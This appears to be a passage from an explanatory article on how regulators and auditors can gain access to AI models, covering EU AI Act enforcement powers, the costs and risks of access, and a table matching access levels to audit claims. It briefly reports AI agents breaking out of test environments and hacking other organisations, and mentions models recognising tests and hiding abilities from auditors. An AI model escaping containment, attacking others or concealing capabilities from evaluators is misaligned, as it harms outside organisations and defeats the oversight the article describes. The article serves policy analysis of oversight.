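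*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the EU, or to check whether the provider is complying with the Act if the information the Office has already requested is insufficient. The Commission can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, but must state its reasons and set a deadline. Under *Article 101*, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or for answering a request with incomplete or misleading information.

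The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, access to the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The access has to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. The regulation came into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

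The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logging that could track the evaluation, as far as needed to protect the evaluation. This could have helped the Japanese regulators whose searches Meta reportedly tracked, but it would not stop a model from recognising a test by its content.

The European Commission's formal powers therefore let it demand everything from black-box to white-box access. It starts with technical discussions with companies, which it calls its "first tool of choice", and says that it may use its formal powers when these are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of the whole enforcement system.

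An early test of these powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reported on December 6 in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission had only sent the companies requests for information, although Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. If it does not, the Commission's powers may be weakest before release, when there are no records of public use and an auditor most needs access to the model.

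### What access costs

Companies worry most about their trade secrets. Even grey-box access can expose them, because an evaluator may be able to infer a model's size and design from its output probabilities. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct the weights themselves. An auditor who works for several developers might also unintentionally pass one company's methods on to another.

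Access can endanger the public too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* gives the example of a malicious evaluator planning a cyberattack with a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. A leaked report on weaknesses in a model's safeguards could help other attackers.

Records raise a privacy problem, because an auditor has to know each person's gender to measure a gap between men and women. European regulators may use personal data only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

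Access also takes labour. The developer needs experienced staff to set up secure systems and answer questions. Le Merrer and Tredan point out that auditors have to tailor white-box methods to each model, which could become too expensive when models change quickly.

Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by letting auditors work through a controlled interface or on their premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts from about 80 countries. They add that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. Secure hardware could protect the model from the auditor and the tests from the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, as of January 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute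 had tried this only on small systems not in public use.

### Matching access to the claim

One kind of access often cannot replace another, so what an auditor needs depends on the claim. This table gives the least access that could support each of five kinds of claim:

| Claim | Least access that could support it | What the auditor still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The system treats two groups differently on average | Records of decisions that include each person's group, or queries plus a representative sample of real cases | The records or answers are honest, and the system has not changed since |
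| The system has a particular fault | Queries, if they can trigger the fault; permission to train the model, if it is hiding an ability | Somebody can recognise the fault when it appears |
| A catastrophic failure is rarer than a stated limit | Queries plus a sample of real use, if enough tests are affordable; otherwise output probabilities or weights as well | The tests include every important cause of failure |
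| The system has no hidden harmful behaviour | The weights, for a small network and a precisely defined behaviour; for a large language model, even full access gives evidence but no proof | The audited model is the one in use |
| The developer acted responsibly | Internal documents, test results and interviews with staff | The company has not hidden or altered the evidence |
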